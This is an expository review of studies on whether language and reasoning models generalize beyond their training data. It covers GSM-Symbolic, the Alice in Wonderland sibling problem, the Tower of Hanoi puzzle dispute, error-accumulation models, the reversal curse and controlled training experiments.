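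Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, argue that the *GSM-Symbolic* results do not show any breakdown in stronger models. In their view, GPT-4o and even the much smaller Llama 3 8B handled the new versions well, and their scores did not vary much from one version to the next. They suspect that contamination may have helped, through either the GSM8K test problems or synthetic training data modelled on them. That is possible, but unless someone can inspect the training data, any good score could be explained away in the same way.

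*GSM-Symbolic* also has a variant that adds an irrelevant clause. Suppose a shop sells 12 apples in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, and five of the apples are small. The shop has still sold 21, but a solver who expects every number to matter may subtract the five. Song and colleagues list irrelevant information among the known causes of reasoning errors in language models. However, adding an irrelevant clause is a less neutral change than altering the numbers, because exam questions rarely mention a quantity for no reason. A pupil who subtracts the small apples may know how to add but have misunderstood what to calculate.

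### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

In May 2024, Nezhurina and colleagues released a much simpler problem, which they named "Alice in Wonderland" (AIW). Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

The researchers tested each model at least 30 times on each of four versions of the problem, all with small numbers, using several styles of prompt. Most models answered correctly less than 40% of the time, and many never did. The best averages were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Sampling noise cannot explain this difference, because the standard error is at most about nine percentage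 points even with 30 attempts.

The usual wrong answer was M, which leaves out Alice herself. On the difficult versions, this error was so common that taking a model's most frequent answer over many attempts would not have helped. Models also tended to give confident explanations for their wrong answers, sometimes with calculations that made no sense.

To test whether the models lacked a basic skill, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family and changed the question. They asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1. Models that had failed the original did well on all three, so they could parse the sentences, do the addition and recognize that Alice is a girl. But they could not reliably combine these skills when asked how many sisters Alice's brother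 has.

The wording is arguably ambiguous, because Alice's siblings could include half-siblings with sisters of their own. But this ambiguity is the same in every version, so it does not explain why accuracy depended so much on the numbers. Nezhurina and colleagues also wrote a variant, "AIW Friends", that replaces siblings with male and female friends and states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. Accuracy still varied widely between versions of this problem.

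NuminaMath-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, won an olympiad-level contest for AI systems in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 private problems, but it almost always answered AIW incorrectly. It did far better on the control questions.

### A model that solved the original but not a close relative

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a few weeks after the AIW problem became public. It solved nearly every version of the original, even when Bob replaced Alice. But its accuracy fell sharply on "AIW Extended", which Nezhurina and colleagues had not yet published. In one version of that problem, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters and Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is seven, because her brothers are Bob and his six brothers.

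Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original problem had leaked into Claude's training. To see whether leakage could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that had scored close to zero, on problems generated from the original template. The fine-tuned model answered most versions of the original almost perfectly and also handled the version with Bob, but it still failed on AIW Extended.

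The experiment shows that training on the original problem is enough to produce Claude's pattern of results, but not that such training caused Claude's results. The few weeks between the problem's publication and Claude's release left little time for leakage, and AIW Extended differs slightly from the original because the solver has to keep track of two named people. The fine-tuned Llama's results are still a reason for caution about later scores, because a model can do well on every version of a template without being able to solve a closely related problem.

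### What reasoning models changed

The journal version of the study, from January 2026, adds reasoning models. They did clearly better than ordinary language models, even very large ones. Nezhurina and colleagues tested the reasoning models on AIW Friends and two harder variants, leaving out the original problem to limit the effect of leakage. The table compares some average scores on AIW Friends with scores on the 2024 AIME, the school competition.

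| Model | AIME 2024 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |

The two 32-billion-parameter models in the table are both built on Qwen 2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, and both learned from the written reasoning of stronger models. s1.1-32B learned from only about a thousand such examples. Since the two models share a basic design, differences in training probably explain why one scored 69.8% and the other almost nothing, although the study does not identify which difference was responsible.

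Most of the reasoning models' accuracy still varied widely between versions of the same problem. In "AIW+", a harder variant about cousins, R1-Distilled-Llama-70B was right nearly every time on some versions but less than 40% of the time on another. The main exception was OpenAI's o1-preview, which solved almost every version of AIW Extended and AIW+. The smaller o1-mini, which had scored higher than o1-preview on some standard tests, almost always failed AIW+. Contamination could have helped o1-preview, but this is hard to check because its training data are secret.

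Nezhurina et al. then wrote a problem about two overlapping circles of colleagues. Matilda belongs to both Alice's circle and Bob's, and the question is how many female colleagues she has. The versions differ only in the number of Alice's female colleagues. Even o1-preview's success rate varied, from below 60% on one version to above 80% on another. With 30 attempts at each version, a gap of 20 points is less than two standard errors, so this is weak evidence unless the actual gap was much wider or the number of attempts much larger.

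The later OpenAI model o3-mini was right more than 90% of the time when M was 1 and less than 10% of the time when M was 6, a difference too large to dismiss as noise. The wording may have contributed. The solver has to notice that Matilda is one of Alice's M female colleagues, and counting her separately gives M + 2 instead of M + 1. This is easier to notice when Alice has only one female colleague, who must be Matilda. The drop was unusual for o3-mini, which averaged above 70% across AIW Friends and the two harder variants. The study's main text describes the model's swings as weak.

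Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse. They built the study around a kind of question that models got wrong, so it shows that a model can solve olympiad problems and still fail an elementary one, but not how often this happens across elementary problems. The results also leave out several generations of OpenAI's models released after o3-mini, which dates from January 2025. If those models solved the published problems, that would be weak evidence of better reasoning, because the problems, their answers and thousands of model responses have been online for anyone to train on.

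## Reasoning models and the puzzle dispute, 2025

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024. It said the new models could "spend more time thinking through problems" before answering, as quoted by ITPro. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025, and Google and Anthropic also had reasoning models by February.

The improvement on some tests was large. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on NLGraph, a benchmark in which they must find a path between two points in a network. On the hard part, DeepSeek's V3 scored 79% and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, scored 96%.

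It was less clear why the scores had risen. The new training might have taught general methods, but reasoning models also write far more before they answer, and developers may have trained them on problems close to the tests. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts at equal token budgets. The two had similar pass@k on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models scored higher on the 2024 AIME, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME. Either reasoning training helps more on harder problems, or fewer of the newer problems had leaked. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one while the models did worse, which hints that problems from the 2024 exam were in the models' training data.

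### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The researchers, who worked at Apple and included several of the team behind *GSM-Symbolic*, then turned to puzzles whose size they could control.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, without moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
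| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. They also scored the final answers of o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked each list of moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

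On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles. On larger ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it. R1 solved the Tower of Hanoi in 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and in almost none with nine.

The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but the chains became shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most were still well below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. On small puzzles, Claude often found the correct solution early in its reasoning, then needlessly explored wrong ones. It found correct solutions late on medium puzzles and found none on the largest.

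Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead authors, stressed another test in a message that Marcus quotes. The researchers put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. It moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the smaller disks on top of it, repeating these steps for each smaller stack. The models still failed at about the same number of disks.

Critics replied that the models probably knew this textbook procedure already, so supplying it added nothing. Shojaee and colleagues answered with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, where supplying an algorithm did not help either. However, that algorithm tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the models still had to search for the solution. The Hanoi result is easier to interpret, and suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a procedure, whether or not they could have found it themselves.

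### Which objections held up

Apple's paper had drawn several rebuttals by mid-June, according to Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025). In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) raised the objections that later studies took up. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

Critics were right that the original experiments included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from a later version of the paper. They added that most of the failures began at three pairs, where a solution exists.

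Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle, ten times each. It reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version is easier than its size suggests, because with four seats every actor can stay with their own agent throughout. Two pairs cross and one returns, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few valid solutions. But it also handled three pairs and a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had mostly failed, so not all reasoning models of the time shared that failure.

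Lawsen's objection about output limits was weaker. A list of Hanoi moves takes about ten tokens per move, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but far too few for 15, which need about 330,000. A later version of Apple's paper dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the collapse came at eight or nine disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 to 5,100 tokens. Lawsen conceded this in a revision and argued instead that models cut long answers short, citing an output that included a statement to that effect.

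Two findings count against early stopping as the main cause. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, so the lists were wrong well before length became a problem. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, continuing from the position it had reached, and it still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often making legal moves back and forth without making progress.

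Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of a list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen could not afford enough trials for firm statistics. The models could state the right procedure, but they may have recalled it, since such programs are common online. The program is the better answer for someone who only needs the puzzle solved, but writing it does not show that a model can carry out the steps itself. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to test that ability.

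Lawsen also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule while Blocks World requires planning. The Blocks World prompt also asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any valid one, though the prompt in Apple's later version no longer does. Sean Goedecke, quoted in Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, similarly objected that the puzzles test "computer-like algorithm-following" more than the reasoning that mathematics needs.

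### How much accumulated error explains

If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake, it solves the Tower of Hanoi with n disks with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

| Disks | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
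| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the success rate falls from 88% with seven disks to 36% with ten, so only a steeper fall than the formula predicts would point to an out-of-distribution failure.

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the formula predicts that the success rate is roughly squared. R1's results fit this well enough, since its 18.2% success rate with eight disks implies about 3% with nine, or less than one success in 25 attempts. Claude's results don't fit, because according to Marcus it scored somewhat under 80% with seven disks and could hardly solve eight at all. Even a 60% success rate with seven would imply 36% with eight, or nine successes in 25 attempts.

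The position of the first mistake is also evidence against a constant error rate. With ten disks, Claude typically made its first illegal move after about 100 moves, which suggests an error rate of around 1% per move. At that rate it would have solved only 73% of five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them, so its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues also ran R1 at temperature zero, a setting that always selects the most probable next token. R1 collapsed at eight disks, one fewer than with sampling. If random sampling had caused the errors, R1 should have done better at temperature zero.

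Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had used the same arithmetic in 2023 to argue that language models are unsuited to long outputs. If every token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely correct only 37% of the time, and the chance quickly approaches zero as answers get longer. The calculation is right, but it assumes that every token has the same error rate, errors are independent, and the model never corrects itself.

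Each assumption is doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that models routinely correct themselves and write coherent text over several pages. It proposes that most tokens are nearly certain given their context and that errors concentrate in a few key tokens. If only ten of the 100 tokens carry a 1% risk of error, the answer is correct about 90% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the assumptions with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each of many common words, then a series of words, and asked for a running total. Under LeCun's assumptions, the number of steps that a model can complete with probability s is

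H = ln(s) / ln(p).

The task length H at which a model has a 50% chance of success is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. The formula that predicts failure on long tasks therefore also implies that small gains in accuracy per step let a model finish much longer tasks.

In practice, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Without a chain of thought, the best of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, was almost perfect on the first step, but more than half of its runs contained an error within 15 steps. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the models' earlier answers. The more mistakes they inserted, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth step. Larger models handled long records better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling mistakes in them. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) had suggested a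 similar mechanism in arithmetic, where a model may continue a wrong answer as if the task were to produce wrong answers.

In ordinary models, one error raises the chance of the next, so LeCun's conclusion is too optimistic for them. This effect disappeared in the Qwen3 reasoning models, whose accuracy at the hundredth step stayed stable even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues then tested how many additions leading models could complete in a single response at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 completed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps. The task is easier to break up than the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add the numbers in any order. Still, such a wide range is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit of the kind LeCun described.

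Errors that depend on each other can also produce a sudden drop in accuracy. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such drops on repetitive tasks with only about 10 to 300 items, far below the models' context limits, and models them by letting an error at one position affect many others. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes more specifically that models lose precision when they have to pick out the right token from many similar ones. Its formula matched the measured error rates of R1 and two Gemini models on several tasks, including some where the prompt supplied the algorithm. A steep drop on a familiar procedure could therefore be an OOD failure, but the drop alone is not enough to establish that.

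### Marcus on the Apple paper

Marcus read the Apple results as further evidence that neural networks fail outside their training distribution. The Tower of Hanoi is an awkward example because, as he notes, the web has plenty of code for solving it. The rules and method are familiar, though complete lists of hundreds of moves are probably rare. If that rarity caused the collapse, it was a failure of length generalization, but the Apple data are not enough to tell this apart from errors that grow with length for other reasons.

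The River Crossing results are better evidence for his view. Claude made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Hanoi puzzle but only about four in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. Accumulated slips probably don't explain failure on such a short solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the models had seen few of them, but they could not check this. River Crossing also allows more choices at each move than Hanoi does.

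Marcus recognized a weakness in the paper's argument, since many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He answered that artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad human-level abilities, should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, and that people's poor memory doesn't excuse the failures of a system with gigabytes of memory. This is a fair standard for a machine that others must rely on, but his original argument was about unfamiliar problems, not reliability. A person who makes a mistake on the ninetieth move may understand the rules perfectly well. Mirzadeh's argument avoids this difficulty because he accepted that people have limits too, and based his criticism on the models' reasoning and their failure to benefit from the algorithm.

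### Longer searches with the same simple rule

Rameshkumar and colleagues wanted puzzles that could become harder without an exponential increase in the number of moves. Their Deep Reasoning Dataset (DeepRD) has 2,220 problems about finding a route through a network. Suppose point 5 leads to points 3 and 4, point 3 leads to 6, and point 4 leads to 1. To get from 5 to 6, a solver has to look two steps ahead to see that 3 is the right choice. This problem has a "lookahead" of two, and it has two branches because 5 has two exits. In a second version, each link is a sentence such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", and the solver has to give the next step of a proof.

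Even the hard problems in NLGraph are easy by this measure, with an average lookahead below about 1.8. Lookahead in DeepRD ranges from 2 to 800. The reasoning models stayed accurate at higher lookaheads than ordinary models did, but their accuracy on the networks dropped abruptly at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, and at lower values when there were more branches. The full o3 model, tested on a few problems with a lookahead of 300 or 512, scored 10% with two branches and zero with more. In the proof version, the drop began at a lookahead between 10 and 64. Scores then settled near one half with two branches and one quarter with four, as guessing would produce.

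The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits, so those limits do not explain these drops. The number of steps alone does not explain them either. On long chains with no branches, the models also failed when the prompt listed the links in random order, but they were almost perfect when it listed them in the order of travel. The route has the same number of steps either way, but a shuffled list forces the model to find each link among hundreds of similar ones. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 chains of thought in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed, and in 15 of them R1 had overlooked a link it needed partway along the route. This fits the hypothesis in *A model of errors in transformers* about picking out one token from many similar ones.

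The researchers concluded that reasoning models do not generalize beyond the complexity of their training examples. They had no access to the training data, so they supported this by measuring problems from other sources. In a network drawn from Wikidata, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile, so most problems there are within the models' range. Mathematical proofs are more likely to exceed that range, since half of those in one large collection run to about 16 lines or more, close to where accuracy in the proof version collapsed. However, a line of a published proof is only roughly equivalent to one step of lookahead. Problems with a long lookahead also have long prompts, so DeepRD cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar complexity from that of prompt length.

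### Hidden rules in familiar games

In a 2025 conference paper, *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues tested models on short problems with unfamiliar rules. They showed models records of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack without stating the rules, and asked what the rules were. Some rules were standard and others were invented. Under one invented rule, a chess piece moved any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Each chess record had about 10 to 12 moves, and every piece appeared at least three times.

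Most models identified more than 90% of the standard rules. On the invented rules, four reasoning models did consistently worse than four ordinary models. For one chess rule, ordinary models such as GPT-4o and V3 scored 55–65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. The task didn't require writing out a long list of moves, so errors accumulating over hundreds of moves cannot be the reason.

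Jin and colleagues explain the result with a model of how a chain of thought changes the error in a tentative answer. If eₖ is the error after step k, then

eₖ = (1 − γα) · eₖ₋₁ − γε,

where γ is how much the step changes the answer, α is how relevant the question asked at that step is, and ε is random error in answering it. A relevant question reduces the error, while a misleading one has a negative α and increases it. Because every step also adds noise, the expected error in this model falls at first and then rises, so reasoning can go on too long.

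Differences in model size may account for some of the gap. The study's "R1" was a 32-billion-parameter version, far smaller than V3. The study also compared Alibaba's QwQ, which has 32 billion parameters, with the company's much larger Qwen2.5-Max, and Grok-3-Mini with the full Grok-2. In addition, GPT-4o, one of the models tested, judged whether each answer matched the true rule.

The researchers improved reasoning models' accuracy without changing their weights, by giving them instructions for dividing up the problem and solving each part, and by limiting the length of their output. In one poker game, a hand of five prime-numbered cards beat three of a kind. Without these changes, o3 reasoned for more than two and a half minutes and concluded that hands with fewer duplicates win. With the added instructions and a 1,000-token limit, it identified the rule about primes in 59 seconds.

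## Experiments in which the training data are known, 2023–2026

Rameshkumar and colleagues had to estimate what their models had been trained on, as anyone testing a commercial model must. Researchers who choose the training data themselves can leave out a rule, a combination or a length, then add examples of it and train again, as Jelassi and colleagues did with multiplication. If a few examples fix the failure, that suggests the training data had too few of them, while a failure that persists after many examples suggests a problem with the architecture, the training method or the model's size.

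Most of these experiments use small models trained on only one artificial task, so their results may not hold for large models. A large model's training data include explanations, worked examples and code from thousands of fields, and some of that may help it apply an unfamiliar rule. Adding parameters to the small model would not test this, because its training data would be just as narrow. As a compromise, some researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model on invented facts or symbols, so that they at least know everything in its training data about those.

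### Lines, waves and sums of the two

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni of Google DeepMind trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on numbers instead of words. Each training sequence listed inputs x with the outputs f(x) of a hidden function, and the model had to predict the output for the next input. The function changed with every sequence, so the model had to work it out from the examples in the prompt.

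In one experiment, the hidden function was always a weighted sum of 20 inputs. All 20 weights were nonzero in half the sequences, and only two were nonzero in the other half. Given 16 examples, a model trained on this mixture predicted each kind of function about as well as a model trained on that kind alone, so it had learned to recognize which kind the examples came from. A model trained only on functions with two nonzero weights did badly on functions with 20, even though both kinds are linear.

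The researchers then trained a model on straight lines and cosine waves and tested it on blends of the two,

f(x) = w · line(x) + (1 − w) · wave(x).

When w was close to 0 or 1, the function was nearly a pure wave or a pure line, and the predictions were reasonable. When both parts contributed substantially, the predictions became erratic. Every function in the training data was either a line or a wave, so the experiment shows that the model did not learn to add the two without examples. A further run with a few blends in the training data would have tested whether it could learn this from examples.

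The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and the researchers expected only about 100 in a billion sequences to have a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model performed well on uncommon frequencies and failed only on those almost absent from the data. This fits a gradual notion of coverage better than Marcus's sharp boundary between inside and outside the training distribution.

Yadlowsky and colleagues are cautious about applying these results to language. They tried to train a version that handled the numbers as tokens, as a language model would, but its loss barely fell. They also note that it is unclear what a "family of tasks" or a blend of two families would be in ordinary text.

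### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) drew attention to a failure in full-sized language models. The researchers fine-tuned models on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random, so the models could not have learned the pairs in pretraining. Models that had learned "A is B" were no more likely to continue "B is" with A than with a random alternative, according to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

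Next-token training helps explain the failure. Training on the sentence about Barrington raises the probability of the description given the name. Bayes' rule relates this to the probability of the name given the description, but a network computes the two separately, so training on one does not ensure that the other changes to match.

Later work suggests that the failure comes more from the training method and data than from a general inability. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Meta's Llama scored 0%. Changing the fine-tuning procedure raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names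 and other chosen phrases intact, and greatly improved performance on reversals. They attribute the problem to Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare, and argue that the problem would persist even in a model trained on the entire internet.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared two ways of giving the same information to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. When they put all the celebrity statements in the prompt, the model reversed them almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned it on the statements, its accuracy on reversals was close to zero, which is worse than guessing among the four names the test offered. The fine-tuned model preferred names it had seen at the end of a sentence in training, whatever the question was.

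The training data contained every fact that the test required, but did not state those facts in the direction of the questions. The failure is therefore difficult to explain as missing information, and also as a missing ability, because the model could reverse a statement that it had just read. For fine-tuning, then, coverage has to include the form in which a fact is stated.

The gap was smaller in other tests. The researchers built a hierarchy of 110 categories modelled on real animals and objects, then replaced the words with invented ones, so that "gruds are a type of abmes" stood for "dogs are a type of mammal". After fine-tuning on 2,200 short articles about this world, the model did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same answers. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked better. But when the only fact the articles gave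 about a category was the larger category it belonged to, the model had trouble inferring its other properties, and putting the articles in the prompt helped very little.

Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning without adding new facts. They had a language model rephrase and reverse each training sentence, and draw inferences by linking each document to the others. A model fine-tuned on the original data plus these inferences did nearly as well on the celebrity reversals as one given the data in its prompt, and did better on many of the other tests.

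### The "mirage" of written-out steps

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (August 2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University applied the same kind of control to chain-of-thought reasoning. They trained models from scratch to apply two operations to short strings of letters. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem names two operations, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the answer. The table shows how often the model's entire output was correct.

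| Operations in training | Operations in the test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| F1 then F1 | F1 then F1 | 100% |
| F1 then F1, F1 then F2, F2 then F1 | F2 then F2 | 0.01% |
| F1 then F1 | F1 then F2 | 0% |
| F1 then F1 | F2 then F2 | 0% |

The last two rows are poor evidence about reasoning because the models had never seen F2, and no solver could know what it does. The models lacked a fact, just as a person might not know that a gross is 144.

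The second row is a fairer test, because the models had practised both operations. They always wrote the correct intermediate string and then nearly always gave the wrong answer. In a separate example of how this happens, a model trained only on F1 then F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, then moved the U to the end and answered HFCU, when a second F1 would have restored HUSP. In the three-combination training set, F2 in first place was always followed by F1, so a model could score 100% by learning "after F2, do F1" and ignoring the name of the second operation. As with Marcus's network that always ended its answers in 0, the data were consistent with the wrong rule, and with only two operations there was little to rule it out.

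Some models also reached correct answers by incorrect steps. After training on F1 then F2, they answered every F2-then-F1 problem correctly but never wrote the right intermediate string in their chain of thought. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model could get the right answer by applying them in the order it had learned.

Changes in length were just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters, and often gave four-letter answers anyway. Training on text grouped into segments of varying length helped. Changes in format, such as inserting a meaningless token into the question, lowered accuracy more gradually as the noise increased.

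Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples of the unfamiliar combinations. About 1.5 examples per 10,000 were generally enough for accuracy to recover quickly. When the letters appeared in unfamiliar arrangements, fine-tuning helped over a narrower range, and it barely helped when the new strings differed from the practised ones in three places.

The study also offers a theorem, which bounds the expected error on the test:

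test error ≤ training error + 2B · Δ + B · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here B is the largest possible loss on a problem, n is the number of training examples, and Δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the two distributions differ. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Because it is an upper limit on the error, a large Δ allows for failure but does not imply it. When training contains only four-letter strings and the test only five-letter ones, the distributions do not overlap and Δ is 1. The limit is then more than 2B, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed B, so the argument depends on the experiments.

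Most of those experiments used models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and models of all sizes failed in similar ways. The current version of the paper adds two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, both scored 100% on two-step problems, 0% on one-step problems and at most 0.3% on three-step problems. This makes it less likely that the failures occur only in tiny models. However, the researchers fine-tuned both models for 24,000 rounds on one rigid format, and the Gemini experiments suggest that models learn particularly inflexibly from narrow fine-tuning.

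In the paper's example from a commercial model, a Gemini model reasoned that 1776 was a leap year but then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both later answered the question correctly, though one question is very little evidence either way.

### New maps and longer routes

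In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) first trained small transformers on random walks through several grid maps, from which the models learned the maps' layout. The researchers then fine-tuned them on shortest paths in one map of 2,000 points and tested whether the models could find shortest paths in the others. The models had to answer with a series of compass directions, without a chain of thought.

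The models found a shortest path on the other maps more than 90% of the time. They had learned the layout of these maps from the random walks, but their training data contained no shortest paths on them. The models must therefore have learned something about finding short routes that did not depend on particular places. The models in the Arizona State study showed no comparable ability with new pairs of operations.

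Performance was worse on paths longer than those in training, even on the training map. To find out why, the researchers split each long path into two halves, each within the trained length, and asked for the halves separately.

| | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path correct, among cases with both halves correct | 81.1% | 58.9% |

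The first row falls by 24 points and the second by five. The two would fall at about the same rate if long paths failed only because they contained more difficult stretches. Instead, most of the decline comes from paths whose halves the model could solve, which is stronger evidence of a length problem than any of the puzzle results from 2025. Unfamiliar positions in the text are an unlikely cause, because the random walks in pretraining were much longer than the test paths. The comparison is imperfect, however, because splitting the path gives the model a point on the correct route that it would otherwise have to find.

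Including paths of 32 or 34 moves as about 1% of the training data largely repaired the failure, raising success on paths of 30 moves to nearly 90%. Adding paths of 22 or 24 moves helped little, even at 12% of the data, and adding paths of 80 moves made performance worse. Sampling ten answers and keeping the shortest raised scores, but they still fell as paths got longer. Reinforcement learning never beat the best fine-tuned model.

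The study also measured which data helped most on new maps. When the amount of training data was small and fixed, one solution to each of many problems gave 94% accuracy, while 32 solutions to each of fewer problems gave 82%. Covering more of the map's points mattered more than combining the same points in more ways, and no number of new combinations made up for leaving most points out. Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 school mathematics problems per category. On problems about profit and gain, accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the training problems covered as many sets of operations as possible, but only to 74% when they offered more variations on fewer sets. On probability, which had only about 200 training problems, the two selections did equally well.

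The models tested on long paths did not write out a chain of thought, so the result is limited evidence about reasoning models. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) used a different artificial task to compare models that answer directly with models that write out a reasoning trace. The direct models quickly lost the ability to handle distances greater than those in training, while the models that wrote out their steps kept it.

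The format of the written reasoning steps also affects how well models generalize. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, fine-tuned models that accept images and text to find routes through grids, varying the format of the maps and the written steps. Steps that copied A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, gave the best accuracy on familiar kinds of map, but steps that combined coordinates with descriptions in words did better on unfamiliar ones, such as larger maps. Models given the map as text consistently outperformed those given an image.

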